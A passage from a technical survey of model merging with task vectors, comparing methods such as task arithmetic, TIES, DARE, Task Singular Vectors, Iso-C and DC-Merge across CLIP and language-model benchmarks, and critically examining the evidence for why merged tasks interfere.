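and the effects of several task vectors would add up exactly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by putting ordinary task vectors into the linear formula. Accuracy on the eight tasks fell from 71.4 to 57.1 percent for the smallest model and from 85.1 to 75.2 for the largest, so task arithmetic in CLIP draws on the nonlinear part of the network as well. Yet the linear version lost less when the vectors were combined. It kept 81.9 percent of its own, lower, single-task accuracy in the smallest model, against 76.5 percent for the ordinary network.

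This suggested fine-tuning the linear formula itself, so that the specialists don't depend on the nonlinear part. With all eight vectors added, linearized fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5.1 points for the smallest model, 5.8 for the middle one and 3.4 for the largest. Negation improved more. For the smallest model, accuracy on the subtracted task fell to 10.9 percent instead of 24.0, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. However, some specialists are a little weaker than ordinary ones, and the gradient term multiplies the computation needed for both training and running the model by a constant factor. The merged result is also a linearized network, so it can't simply be loaded as an ordinary CLIP model. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* pursues the same goal by updating only some of the weights.

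Linearity by itself does not prevent interference. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that in the linear formula, task j leaves task i alone only if

τⱼᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x in Dᵢ

The weight change for task j must lie in directions that barely affect the outputs on task i's inputs. Pretraining appears to create such directions. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's architecture from random weights, the specialists of the smallest model reached 48.5 percent on average, but adding all their task vectors to the starting network gave 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network. As with averaging, a shared random start was not enough, and the starting network already had to process different kinds of images differently.

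Liu and colleagues object that weight disentanglement describes success without explaining it. This is fair, since the definition restates what one wants from task arithmetic. Their explanation is "task-feature specialization". They define a feature as one column of a layer's weight matrix and assume that each task's results depend on its own set of columns, with no overlap. They prove that disentanglement follows from this assumption and the linear formula. They concede that real tasks share features, and their proof does not cover that case. For example, a car classifier and a traffic-sign classifier presumably both need edges and colors.

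### Do task vectors have to be orthogonal?

A popular explanation for why addition works is geometric. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that the task vectors of different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), and suggested that this lets them combine with little interference.

When each task vector is a single gradient step, orthogonal vectors do not interfere with each other, to first order. The dot product of two such vectors is η²∇L₁·∇L₂, and adding the second vector changes the first task's loss by about −η∇L₁·∇L₂, so if the dot product is zero, this change is zero too. But a positive dot product means that the second task's step lowers the first task's loss, and orthogonal vectors lack this benefit.

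After longer fine-tuning, orthogonality no longer reliably indicates whether task vectors will combine without interference. In the two-unit network A, which computes |x|, raising either the first output weight or the first input weight from 1 to 3 makes the positive side three times as steep. The two task vectors are orthogonal because they change different weights, and adding either one to A gives a network that outputs 6 at x = 2. Adding both gives a network that outputs 18, because the two factors of three multiply. Two task vectors can also combine perfectly while being far from orthogonal, because they may share a large change to a weight that affects neither task.

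Random vectors in high dimensions are also usually nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors with n entries is typically around 1/√n in magnitude, or 0.001 for a million entries. Near-orthogonality between two task vectors is therefore weak evidence of what they do.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar view by another route. In their theory, task-feature specialization produces both disentanglement and orthogonal weights, so orthogonality doesn't directly cause disentanglement. As evidence, they show that the angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16 cluster sharply around 90 degrees. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the angles between random columns of length 768, the model's width, would also mostly fall within a few degrees of 90. Their more useful result is that adding a penalty during fine-tuning to push the columns of each weight update toward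 orthogonality improved several forms of task arithmetic.

### When addition and negation provably work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, point out that the original experiments covered mostly near-orthogonal tasks, so they could not show what happens with other tasks. They trained an image model to tell odd from even digits, which they colored red or green. Learning one task helped with the other when the colors went with the same answers in both datasets. The tasks contradicted each other when the colors were reversed in the second dataset, and were roughly unrelated when color carried no information there. They then added the first task vector in full and the second multiplied by a coefficient λ.

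| Relation between the tasks | Goal | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 (%) | Accuracy on task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | keep both | 1.4 | 91.83 | 88.40 |
| Unrelated | remove task 2 | −0.6 | 95.02 | 50.34 |
| Helpful | keep both | 0.2 | 95.62 | 92.46 |
| Helpful | remove task 2 | 0.0 | 95.20 | 90.51 |
| Contradictory | keep both | 0.6 | 79.54 | 62.52 |
| Contradictory | remove task 2 | −1.0 | 94.21 | 4.97 |

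The pair whose tasks most supported each other combined best, which counts against orthogonality as a requirement for addition. However, the best λ was only 0.2, because the first vector already provided most of what the second task needed. For the same reason, nothing could remove the second task without also removing the first. With contradictory tasks, the model's 4.97 percent accuracy doesn't mean it forgot the second task, since guessing between odd and even would give 50 percent. It reliably gives the wrong answer, presumably because it still goes by color. Only the unrelated pair shows forgetting in the ordinary sense.

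Li and colleagues prove matching results for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task has a pattern, and the label depends on whether that pattern or its opposite occurs more often in the input. Let ρ be the correlation between the two tasks' patterns. The merged model succeeds at both tasks if ρ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − ρ + β, where β is a small constant. The error bound for the first task contains the term |λ|β, so the guarantee fails if λ is very large. If ρ is negative, no λ gives a low error on both tasks. Removing the second task works with λ ≤ 0 when the tasks are unrelated and with a moderately negative λ when they contradict each other. When the tasks are positively correlated, removal works only if the correlation is weak. Unlike the linearized theory, the proof keeps the network's nonlinearity, but it covers only a tiny architecture and artificial data. The evidence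 that the results extend to large language models is experimental.

The same theory covers tasks for which no task vector exists. If the new task's pattern overlaps with at least one known pattern, combining the existing task vectors with suitable coefficients can produce a model that handles it. In a test with colored digits, one available task resembled the new one and the other contradicted it. The models fine-tuned on these two tasks scored 88.10 and 45.06 percent on the new task. Adding 1.2 times the first vector and subtracting 0.6 times the second gave 91.74 percent, close to the 92.21 percent of a model fine-tuned directly on the new task. Finding those coefficients required testing candidates on the new task, so the method still needed some labeled examples.

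### Solutions that no sum can reach

Whatever the coefficients, the merged model lies in the span of the task vectors, the set of points reachable by adding multiples of them to the base model. With nine tasks, this is a nine-dimensional slice of a space with millions of dimensions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, asked whether the slice contains the best multi-task models. They trained the merged weights directly on the held-out data normally used to choose coefficients.

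On nine image tasks with CLIP ViT-B/32, this improved the plain sum of task vectors by 17.7 percentage points. Almost all of the change was in directions outside the span, and applying only the part inside it lowered accuracy by 0.04 points. Training on the held-out data beat tuning the coefficients even with only one example per class. A cruder method, which adds a single new direction to the span and then samples random weights, also helped the same CLIP model, raising the best score from 65.10 to 68.76 percent. It did not help Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, which scored 80.22 percent, compared with 80.51 percent for the best point in the span.

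On the vision tasks, training the base model on only the held-out data did better than adding task vectors with tuned coefficients. That training worked better when it started from the base model plus the sum of the task vectors than from the base model itself.

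## Why do task vectors interfere, and do the repairs work?

The more task vectors a user adds, the less each task benefits. With eight, the smallest CLIP model, ViT-B/32, kept about three-quarters of the specialists' accuracy. *Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share falls to 66.8 percent with 20.

A single linear layer shows where the loss comes from. The specialist for task i turns an input x into (W + τᵢ)x. The merged model turns it into (W + τₘ)x, where τₘ is the merged task vector for that layer, so its output differs from the specialist's by (τₘ − τᵢ)x. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) calls τₘ − τᵢ the interference vector.

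Researchers have proposed five reasons why this error grows large. Task vectors may have opposite signs at the same weight, or contain many small changes that dilute the important ones. They may use the same directions in a layer's weight matrix. Some may be so much larger than others that they dominate the sum. Finally, x may change because merging altered the earlier layers.

### Opposite signs and small changes

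Yadav and colleagues designed TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") to deal with opposite signs and small changes:

1. In each task vector, keep the entries of largest magnitude, by default the top 20 percent, and set the rest to zero.
2. At each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total as the elected sign.
3. Average the nonzero entries that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.
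4. Multiply the result by a scaling coefficient λ and add it to the base model.

The table applies the first three steps to two task vectors with three entries each, keeping the two largest entries of each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
| τ₂ | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.02 |
| Plain addition | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| τ₁ after trimming | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| τ₂ after trimming | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
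| Elected sign | + | − | none |
| TIES | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

Plain addition nearly cancels the large change that task 1 makes to the first weight, and TIES restores it. But task 2 needs a change of −0.4 to that weight. The merged change is 0.5 away from that under plain addition and 0.9 away under TIES. Electing a sign therefore protects one task but makes the merge worse for the other.

Yadav and colleagues give evidence for both causes. Across eleven specialists, keeping only the largest 20 percent of the changes was enough to maintain performance. Sign conflicts remained after this trimming, even between two models, and became more common as the number of models grew. Flipping the signs of the largest entries in a single task vector made performance collapse, while flipping the smaller ones had little effect. This last experiment involved no merging, so it shows only that each specialist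 depends on the signs of its large entries.

A further experiment used the language model T0-3B, fine-tuned with (IA)³, which trains only small vectors that rescale the model's internal signals. The researchers trained one model jointly on all eleven tasks and gave TIES the signs from that model's task vector. The merged model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the joint model's 73.1. Since the signs came from joint training, part of the gain may depend on information that no merging rule could extract from the separate task vectors.

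On held-out data for the language model T5-base, TIES scored 74.5. Changing one step at a time lowered the score to 73.0 without trimming, 73.1 without sign election, 72.6 when the average included the trimmed zeros, and 72.0 when λ was fixed at 1. With (IA)³, trimming contributed 0.1 points and tuning λ contributed 5.2. The steps that mattered most control the overall size of the merged change. This fits the account of Yadav and colleagues, in which both causes of interference do harm by shrinking the merged values.

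On the benchmarks where Yadav and colleagues introduced it, TIES beat task arithmetic every time when both could use held-out data for tuning:

| Model and number of tasks | Task arithmetic | TIES | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 7 language tasks | 73.2 | 73.9 | 83.6 |
| T5-large, 7 language tasks | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| T0-3B with (IA)³, 11 language tasks | 63.9 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 image tasks | 70.1 | 73.6 | 88.9 |
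| CLIP ViT-L/14, 8 image tasks | 84.5 | 86.0 | 93.5 |

These gains close 7 to 27 percent of the gap to joint training. With fixed settings and no held-out data, TIES beat task arithmetic by much more on ViT-B/32 (72.4 against 60.4) but scored lower on T5-base (69.7 against 73.2).

### Are the small changes noise?

DARE ("drop and rescale"), introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, regardless of its size, and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, an entry of 0.5 becomes 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.5. The user then merges the thinned task vectors by task arithmetic, TIES or another method.

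A layer's output adds up many such entries, each multiplied by part of the input, so the random errors tend to cancel. If the change in an output is the sum of n equal contributions, its typical relative error after DARE is

√( p / ((1 − p)n) )

For n = 10,000, the error is 3 percent at p = 0.9 and 10 percent at p = 0.99. It is larger if the contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses the same law-of-large-numbers argument to explain why DARE barely changes the loss.

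Yu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They dropped 90 percent of the changes that fine-tuning had made to WizardMath-7B, a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, and rescaled the rest. The model's internal signals still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals, compared with about 0.68 without rescaling. The 70-billion-weight version of WizardMath still worked with 99 percent of the changes dropped, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed.

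DARE also fails when the changes are large. The coding model WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, and most of its weights are within 0.0002 of Code Llama's. Yu and colleagues measured its task vector from Llama 2, the model Code Llama was built from, where the differences often exceed 0.01. Dropping only 10 percent of these differences cut the model's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 63.4 to 0.

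In these experiments, dropping entries at random usually did less damage than dropping the smallest ones, especially at high drop rates. This is evidence against calling the small changes noise, because dropping entries that did nothing should have done less damage than dropping entries at random. The small entries seem to be redundant, so a random tenth of them, enlarged tenfold, can replace the full set.

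DARE may not reduce interference. At p = 0.9, two task vectors both keep their entries for the same weight only 1 percent of the time, so direct clashes become rare, but the surviving entries are ten times as large. The sum of the task vectors is the same on average as before, so there is little reason to expect DARE to improve plain addition much. On eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, adding DARE to five merging methods for BERT and RoBERTa changed their average results by between −0.03 and +0.84 percent.

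Yu and colleagues report larger gains for 13-billion-weight Llama 2 models, but DARE accounts for little of the best-known one. That gain is a 19.57 percent improvement on the coding benchmark MBPP, from 27.6 for a coding model to 33.0 after merging it with an instruction-following model. The same merge without DARE scored 32.4, and the instruction-following model alone scored 34.0. When the team merged three models by task arithmetic, DARE raised the HumanEval score from 18.3 to 23.2 but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 58.5 to 56.5. The team did not compare the merged Llama models with a jointly trained model.

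### Overlapping directions in a layer

TIES and DARE treat a task vector as a long list of separate numbers. Within one layer, though, these numbers form a matrix, and singular value decomposition (SVD) writes that matrix as a sum of simple parts:

τ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to the input along a direction vⱼ and changes the output along a direction uⱼ. The singular value σⱼ is the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Within one task vector, the input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions, but directions from different tasks need not be.

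Gargiulo and colleagues found that a few parts carry most of what a specialist learned. Keeping only the strongest 3 percent in each layer lowered the average accuracy of 20 ViT-B/32 specialists by 1.5 points. Their merging method, for T tasks, works layer by layer:

1. Decompose each task's matrix and keep the strongest 1/T of its parts.
2. Put the output directions of all tasks side by side in a matrix U, and the input directions in a matrix V.
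3. Replace U with the nearest matrix whose columns are at right angles, and do the same for V. If the SVD of U is PDQᵀ, the nearest such matrix is PQᵀ.
4. Rebuild the merged matrix from the new directions and the old singular values, and add it to the base model.

Suppose two tasks have the output directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. According to Gargiulo and colleagues, the tasks interact in proportion to the cosine of that angle, here 0.6, and the interaction may help or harm. The third step changes the directions to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). This removes the overlap, but it also rotates each direction by 18 degrees, which distorts both tasks somewhat.

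The team tested the two main components separately on ViT-B/32. The figures are the percentage of the specialists' accuracy that the merged model keeps.

| Version | 8 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 76.5 | 66.8 |
| Strongest parts only | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Right angles only | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Both | 92.3 | 84.3 |

Discarding the weak parts was slightly harmful on its own, which is further evidence that small changes are not the main source of interference. *AdaRank* (2025) points out that each task is decomposed separately, so the parts kept for one task can still overlap with those kept for others.

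Crisostomi explains that the same step helps so much in combination because it leaves fewer directions to make orthogonal. A layer 768 units wide has room for only 768 orthogonal directions. Eight complete task matrices may contain 6,144 in total, which no rotation can separate without severe distortion. Keeping an eighth of the parts from each task reduces the total to exactly 768.

Liu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *GLOBA*, examined overlap more directly. They expressed the task vectors of two Llama 2 models in a common set of input and output directions, then added selected pieces of one task vector to the other model. Pieces that shared neither input nor output directions with the recipient's task vector were almost harmless, changing the recipient's score by between −1.0 and +2.2 percent in six pairings.

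Such pieces may be harmless partly because they do very little. Adding them from an instruction-following model to WizardMath-7B raised its instruction-following score only from 13.0 to 13.4, while the instruction-following model scored 41.9. The accompanying proof shows that the two contributions to a layer's output cannot cancel each other, but an input from one task may still activate the other task's change, so the proof does not establish that the merge is "conflict-free".

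The effect of overlapping pieces varied from pair to pair. When the donor was a coding model, adding only the entries with the same sign in both task vectors cut WizardMath-7B's GSM8K score from 51.6 to 5.4, and adding only those with opposite signs cut it to 0. With an instruction-following donor, the same-sign entries raised the score from 49.2 to 52.0, and the opposite-sign entries lowered it to 44.4. These signs refer to the common directions, not to individual weights, but the results still make it doubtful that matching signs reliably show which entries are safe to add.

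The most extreme drops are hard to interpret because some of the damage must come from adding one piece without the others that normally accompany it. WizardMath-7B scored 43.1 with all pieces of the coding model added, far better than with either kind of directly overlapping piece alone.

### Unequal sizes

Overlap can even help. Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, measured how much of each CLIP specialist's task vector lies within the main output directions of the summed task vector. Across eight tasks, this share had a correlation of 0.88 with the fraction of the specialist's improvement over the base model that the merged model reproduced. The cosine similarity between each task vector and the sum had no clear relation to success. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that whole task vectors can look nearly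 orthogonal while their strongest directions overlap considerably.

The tasks that did best were related to others in the set. Two datasets of digits and one of traffic signs shared many directions, as did two of satellite images. Car models, textures and scenes shared fewer and did worse. Marczak and colleagues conclude that related tasks reinforce one another until a few directions dominate the sum, leaving the remaining tasks too weak. Similarly, a large classification vector could dominate a small task vector that encodes a model's refusals.

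The simpler remedy, Iso-C, computes the SVD of the summed task vector in each layer and replaces every singular value with the mean. If the sum has singular values 9 and 1, both become 5. The user then scales the result by a coefficient chosen on held-out data. A longer version, Iso-CTS, by default keeps the strongest 80 percent of the sum's directions and replaces the rest with directions from individual tasks that the shared directions miss. It then makes all the directions orthogonal and gives them equal singular values.

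To support the claim that the imbalance causes the loss, the team gradually made the singular values equal. Accuracy rose on every task. The overlap between each task and the merged model also rose, but part of that increase is automatic. A matrix with more even singular values has more main directions, so more of any task vector falls within them.

Iso-C makes the singular values of the sum equal but leaves its directions unchanged. It still scored 86.3 percent on eight tasks with ViT-B/32, against 85.9 for the method of Gargiulo and colleagues, which separates the tasks' directions. Their method also makes singular values equal when it replaces PDQᵀ with PQᵀ, though those of the collected directions rather than those of the sum. When several tasks use the same direction, the corresponding entry of D is large, and this step shrinks it. Some of the benefit of separating tasks may therefore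 come from shrinking the dominant directions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in *DC-Merge* (2026). They worked mainly with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts each layer's change to a small number of directions. A specialist's performance fell steadily when they randomly altered the directions in its task vector, but barely changed when they redistributed the strengths and left the directions alone. That tolerance for changes in strength helps explain why flattening is safe.

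One method evens out the singular values within each task vector, then merges the task vectors in a shared set of orthogonal directions. When eight ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned with LoRA on different tasks were merged, plain addition kept 61.7 percent of their accuracy. Evening out the singular values raised this to 69.1 percent, merging in the shared directions raised it to 68.1, and doing both raised it to 73.8. The joint gain of 12.1 points is close to the 13.8-point sum of the separate gains, so the two repairs mostly address different problems.

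After merging, Zhang and colleagues also delete every entry that links the input directions assigned to one task with the output directions assigned to another. With ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, omitting this step lowered the share of accuracy kept by ViT-B/32 from 93.6 to 88.0 percent for eight tasks, and from 88.2 to 77.6 percent for 20. This is good evidence that overlap between tasks does harm, and that the harm grows with the number of tasks.

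### Changed activations

There is less evidence that altered layer inputs cause interference. Son and colleagues found that layer inputs change little during fine-tuning, and the merging method in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* depends on that. But a merged model combines several sets of changes, so its layer inputs could change more.

RegMean, an older method, uses activations directly. It picks each layer's merged weights so that the layer's outputs are as close as possible, in the least-squares sense, to those of every specialist on that specialist's own inputs. If Xᵢ holds the inputs for task i as rows and Wᵢ holds the specialist's weights, the solution is

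W = (ΣXᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ ΣXᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

In tests by Yadav and colleagues, RegMean, which matches activations one layer at a time, scored higher than task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 (71.8 against 70.1) but lower on T5-base (71.2 against 73.2). Layer-by-layer matching therefore isn't a reliable fix for interference.

Lee, Jeong and Yoon, in *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (2026), measured the fraction of a layer's input that falls outside the directions a task's LoRA update responds to. Both the specialists and a model merged through task arithmetic classified images more accurately when this fraction was smaller. Unusual images may be harder to classify and also fit the update less well, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Measuring the fraction requires no labels, and Lee and colleagues use it to choose the merging proportions.

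### How close do the repairs come to joint training?

Most of these methods were first applied to CLIP image classifiers. Later work increased the number of datasets from the original eight to 14 and 20. The table gives average accuracy in percent, compiled by Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | ViT-B/32, 14 tasks | ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | ViT-L/14, 14 tasks | ViT-L/14, 20 tasks |
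|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.8 | 65.3 | 60.5 | 84.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| TIES | 75.1 | 68.0 | 63.4 | 86.9 | 79.5 | 75.7 |
| Task Singular Vectors | 85.9 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Iso-CTS | 86.2 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 94.7 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| DC-Merge | 87.1 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Separate specialists | 92.8 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 94.7 |

The largest gains came when methods began to work on directions instead of individual weights. Task Singular Vectors scored 15.1 points higher than task arithmetic on eight tasks with ViT-B/32, and 16.6 points higher on 20 tasks. Iso-CTS and DC-Merge have since added only a few points, mostly on the larger sets of tasks.

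The closest baseline for joint training is the eight-task result of Yadav and colleagues, 88.9 percent for ViT-B/32 and 93.5 percent for ViT-L/14. DC-Merge scores within two points below the first figure and exceeds the second. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different specialists, and those of Yadav and colleagues were somewhat weaker. The results for 14 and 20 tasks have no joint-training baseline. With 20 tasks, DC-Merge trails the separate specialists by 10.8 points on ViT-B/32 and by 4.2 on ViT-L/14.

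These datasets are a favorable test because handwritten digits, satellite images and cars look so different that a network can easily process them separately. The skills of language models are much harder to keep apart. Marczak and colleagues added language tasks to the published version of their paper, but their original evidence came only from vision tasks. Lee and colleagues note that existing methods often fail when some tasks require predicting a category and others a number, such as the distance to each point in a scene.

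How well merging works also depends on how the models were fine-tuned. On eight tasks with ViT-B/32, DC-Merge kept 93.6 percent of the specialists' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning but only 73.9 percent after LoRA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a LoRA update has too few directions for any redundancy, so an error in one of them does more damage.

DC-Merge was also used to merge eight LoRA versions of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The merged model scored 59.6, compared with 53.9 for task arithmetic, 63.6 for a jointly trained model and 69.2 for the separate specialists. On four tasks that none of the models had trained on, the merged model scored 39.8 and the jointly trained one 36.1.

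## How reliable is merging for language models, and can success be predicted?

Methods for reducing interference usually assume that each model was fine-tuned for a different task. But in public collections of language models, several developers may have fine-tuned the same base model for similar or opposite purposes.

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging under these conditions. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The 12 versions of Llama 3.2 3B include models for home automation and for judging business pitches. One has extra safety training, and another is "abliterated", meaning its developer removed its tendency to refuse requests.

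For each base model, they drew 15 random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tuned models and merged every subset with every method. They also merged all 12. The methods were task arithmetic, TIES, Task Singular Vectors, Iso-C, Model Stock and Subspace Boosting. Model Stock moves only part of the way from the base model to the average of the fine-tuned ones, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions of a merged task vector. They scored the merged models on 16 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

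The table averages over the four base models. Each cell gives the mean change from the base model in percentage points, followed by the share of merges that beat the base model.

| Method | 2 models merged | 6 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.74 (100%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.09 (82%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.18 (87%) | +0.13 (75%) |
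| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 (23%) | −0.37 (63%) | +1.07 (100%) |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 (72%) | +0.31 (97%) | +0.36 (100%) |
| Task Singular Vectors | −1.41 (22%) | −2.04 (8%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.97 (12%) | −5.36 (0%) |

Task arithmetic beat the base model in every merge of six or more models, but usually by less than one point. Only Llama 3.1 8B gained more than one point, improving by 1.56 with all 12 models merged. Even the small gains are notable because the individual fine-tuned models scored 1.11 points below their base model on average, and only a quarter of them beat it. The curvature argument for model soups predicts this pattern.

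Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tuned model for three of the four base models. But the scores they give for the best single models must be too low. In the same table, 75 percent of the individual Qwen3 4B models score above the supposed best one, and the same is true of 67 percent of the models for Qwen3 8B and 17 percent for each version of Llama. Only the comparison with the base model is therefore usable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the merge of all 12 models scored 0.58 points below even the understated best score.

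### A plain average under another name

The "task arithmetic" in this study is a plain average, or uniform soup, because the merging software divided the sum of the task vectors by their number and the team set the scaling coefficient λ to 1. The task vectors were nearly orthogonal. If n orthogonal vectors all have length ℓ, their average has length ℓ/√n and their sum has length ℓ√n. With 12 models, the average is 0.29ℓ from the base model and the sum is 3.46ℓ away. The average is so close to the base model that changing λ between 0.1 and 1.9 made almost no difference, and accuracy dropped only at λ = 10. When the team turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

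Scale also explains much of the other methods' performance. TIES discards the entries that would cancel in an average, so its task vector stays larger. Its accuracy fell steadily as the scaling factor λ rose from 0.1. The main comparison used 0.1, at which TIES changes the base model too little to help or harm it much. Model Stock moves a fraction t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ) of the way from the base model to the average, where θ is the typical angle between the task vectors. For orthogonal vectors t is zero, so the method returns the base model.

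Task Singular Vectors and Iso-C ended up between 100 and more than 300 units from the base model, while the other methods generally stayed within 50. Iso-C's distance shows that the comparison was unequal, because flattening the singular values can only shorten a task vector. For example, flattening values of 9 and 1 to 5 each reduces the length from about 9.1 to 7.1. Iso-C would therefore have stayed closer to the base model than task arithmetic did if it had been applied to the averaged task vector. It must have started from a larger update, presumably the undivided sum. The team also fixed the scale at 1 instead of tuning it on held-out data.

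The experiment therefore supports the claim that averaging many unrelated fine-tuned models is fairly safe and slightly useful, while moving several times further from the base model does damage. It doesn't show that simple methods beat sophisticated ones, since we don't know how Iso-C would perform at a suitable scale.

Hitit and colleagues blame the failures on mixing overlapping and conflicting models. To test this, they merged three mathematics models and three medical ones for each of the two Qwen3 base models. Merging all six gave nearly the same scores on each subject as merging only the three models for that subject, although Iso-C and Subspace Boosting showed larger gaps on the 4B model. This is good evidence that adding a second, separate subject lowers scores only slightly. It is weaker evidence about the main experiment, which merged up to 12 models and used different tests.

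### Specialists with separate jobs

In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight base models (the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama and two Gemma models) separately on five areas: instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They then merged the five specialists made from each base model. Their score is the merged model's result in each area as a percentage of the specialist's, averaged over the five areas, so 100 means that the merged model does as well as the specialists on average.

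| Base model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
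| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 106.5 |

Here task arithmetic multiplies the sum of the task vectors by a coefficient tuned on related tasks. With five models, a coefficient of 0.2 gives the plain average. The tuning apparently chose 0.2 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, since the two methods have identical scores on all five subjects, but on Llama-3.2-3B it raised the score from 57.0 to 72.9. Averaging had nearly erased that model's ability to follow instructions, with 7.2 percent accuracy compared with 25.3 percent for the tuned merge.

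Localize-and-Stitch, the team's own method, scored highest overall, at 89.7. It keeps only the weights it identifies as important for each task. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

Five of the 12 fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B models that Hitit and colleagues merged are these same MergeBench specialists. The studies reach different conclusions about merging partly because they measure success differently. A merged model can keep most of what the specialists learned and still perform worse than the base model on other tasks. When He and colleagues merged the Gemma-2-9B specialists by task arithmetic, the merged model kept 91.1 percent of the specialists' performance. On tests outside the five subjects, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation, it kept only 75.2 percent of the base model's performance.

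Even on general tests, the two studies report opposite results for plain averaging. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the five MergeBench specialists reduced general performance to 85.6 percent of the base model's, while Hitit and colleagues found gains from averaging public models. The tests may explain part of the difference, since several in MergeBench require the model to write out an answer. The strength of the fine-tuning and the number of models may also explain part of it, because an average of 12 models includes only a twelfth of each model's change.

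He and colleagues found that one model trained on all five subjects generally did better on them than the merged models, particularly when the subjects did not conflict and the data was well balanced. But the jointly trained model lost more of its other abilities. They point out that training five specialists takes about as much compute as training one joint model. Merging therefore saves little compute unless the specialists already exist.

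### Does a bigger model help?

He and colleagues conclude that merging works better on stronger base models, whether larger or instruction-tuned. They cite similar findings from Prateek Yadav, first author of the TIES paper, and colleagues, who merged versions of Google's PaLM-2 with up to 64 billion weights. That study used closed models and relatively easy tasks, such as judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases, so outsiders cannot check whether the result extends to harder skills.

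Part of the advantage may come from the scoring. A strong base model can already do much of what its specialists do, and a merge that transfers nothing from them keeps that ability. This would raise the MergeBench score for instruction-tuned models in particular.

Other studies found no steady benefit from size. In Hitit and colleagues' experiment, averaging all 12 models helped the larger Llama more than the smaller one, but helped the larger Qwen slightly less than the smaller one. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, averaged specialists in eight language-understanding tasks. The merged models performed worse than the specialists by an average of 13.7 percent for Qwen2.5 3B, 17.4 percent for the 7B version and 19.0 percent for the 14B version. For T5, the average drop shrank from 29.0 percent in the smallest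 version to 20.0 percent in the largest. The drops varied so much between tasks that neither trend is firm.

### What the base model already knows

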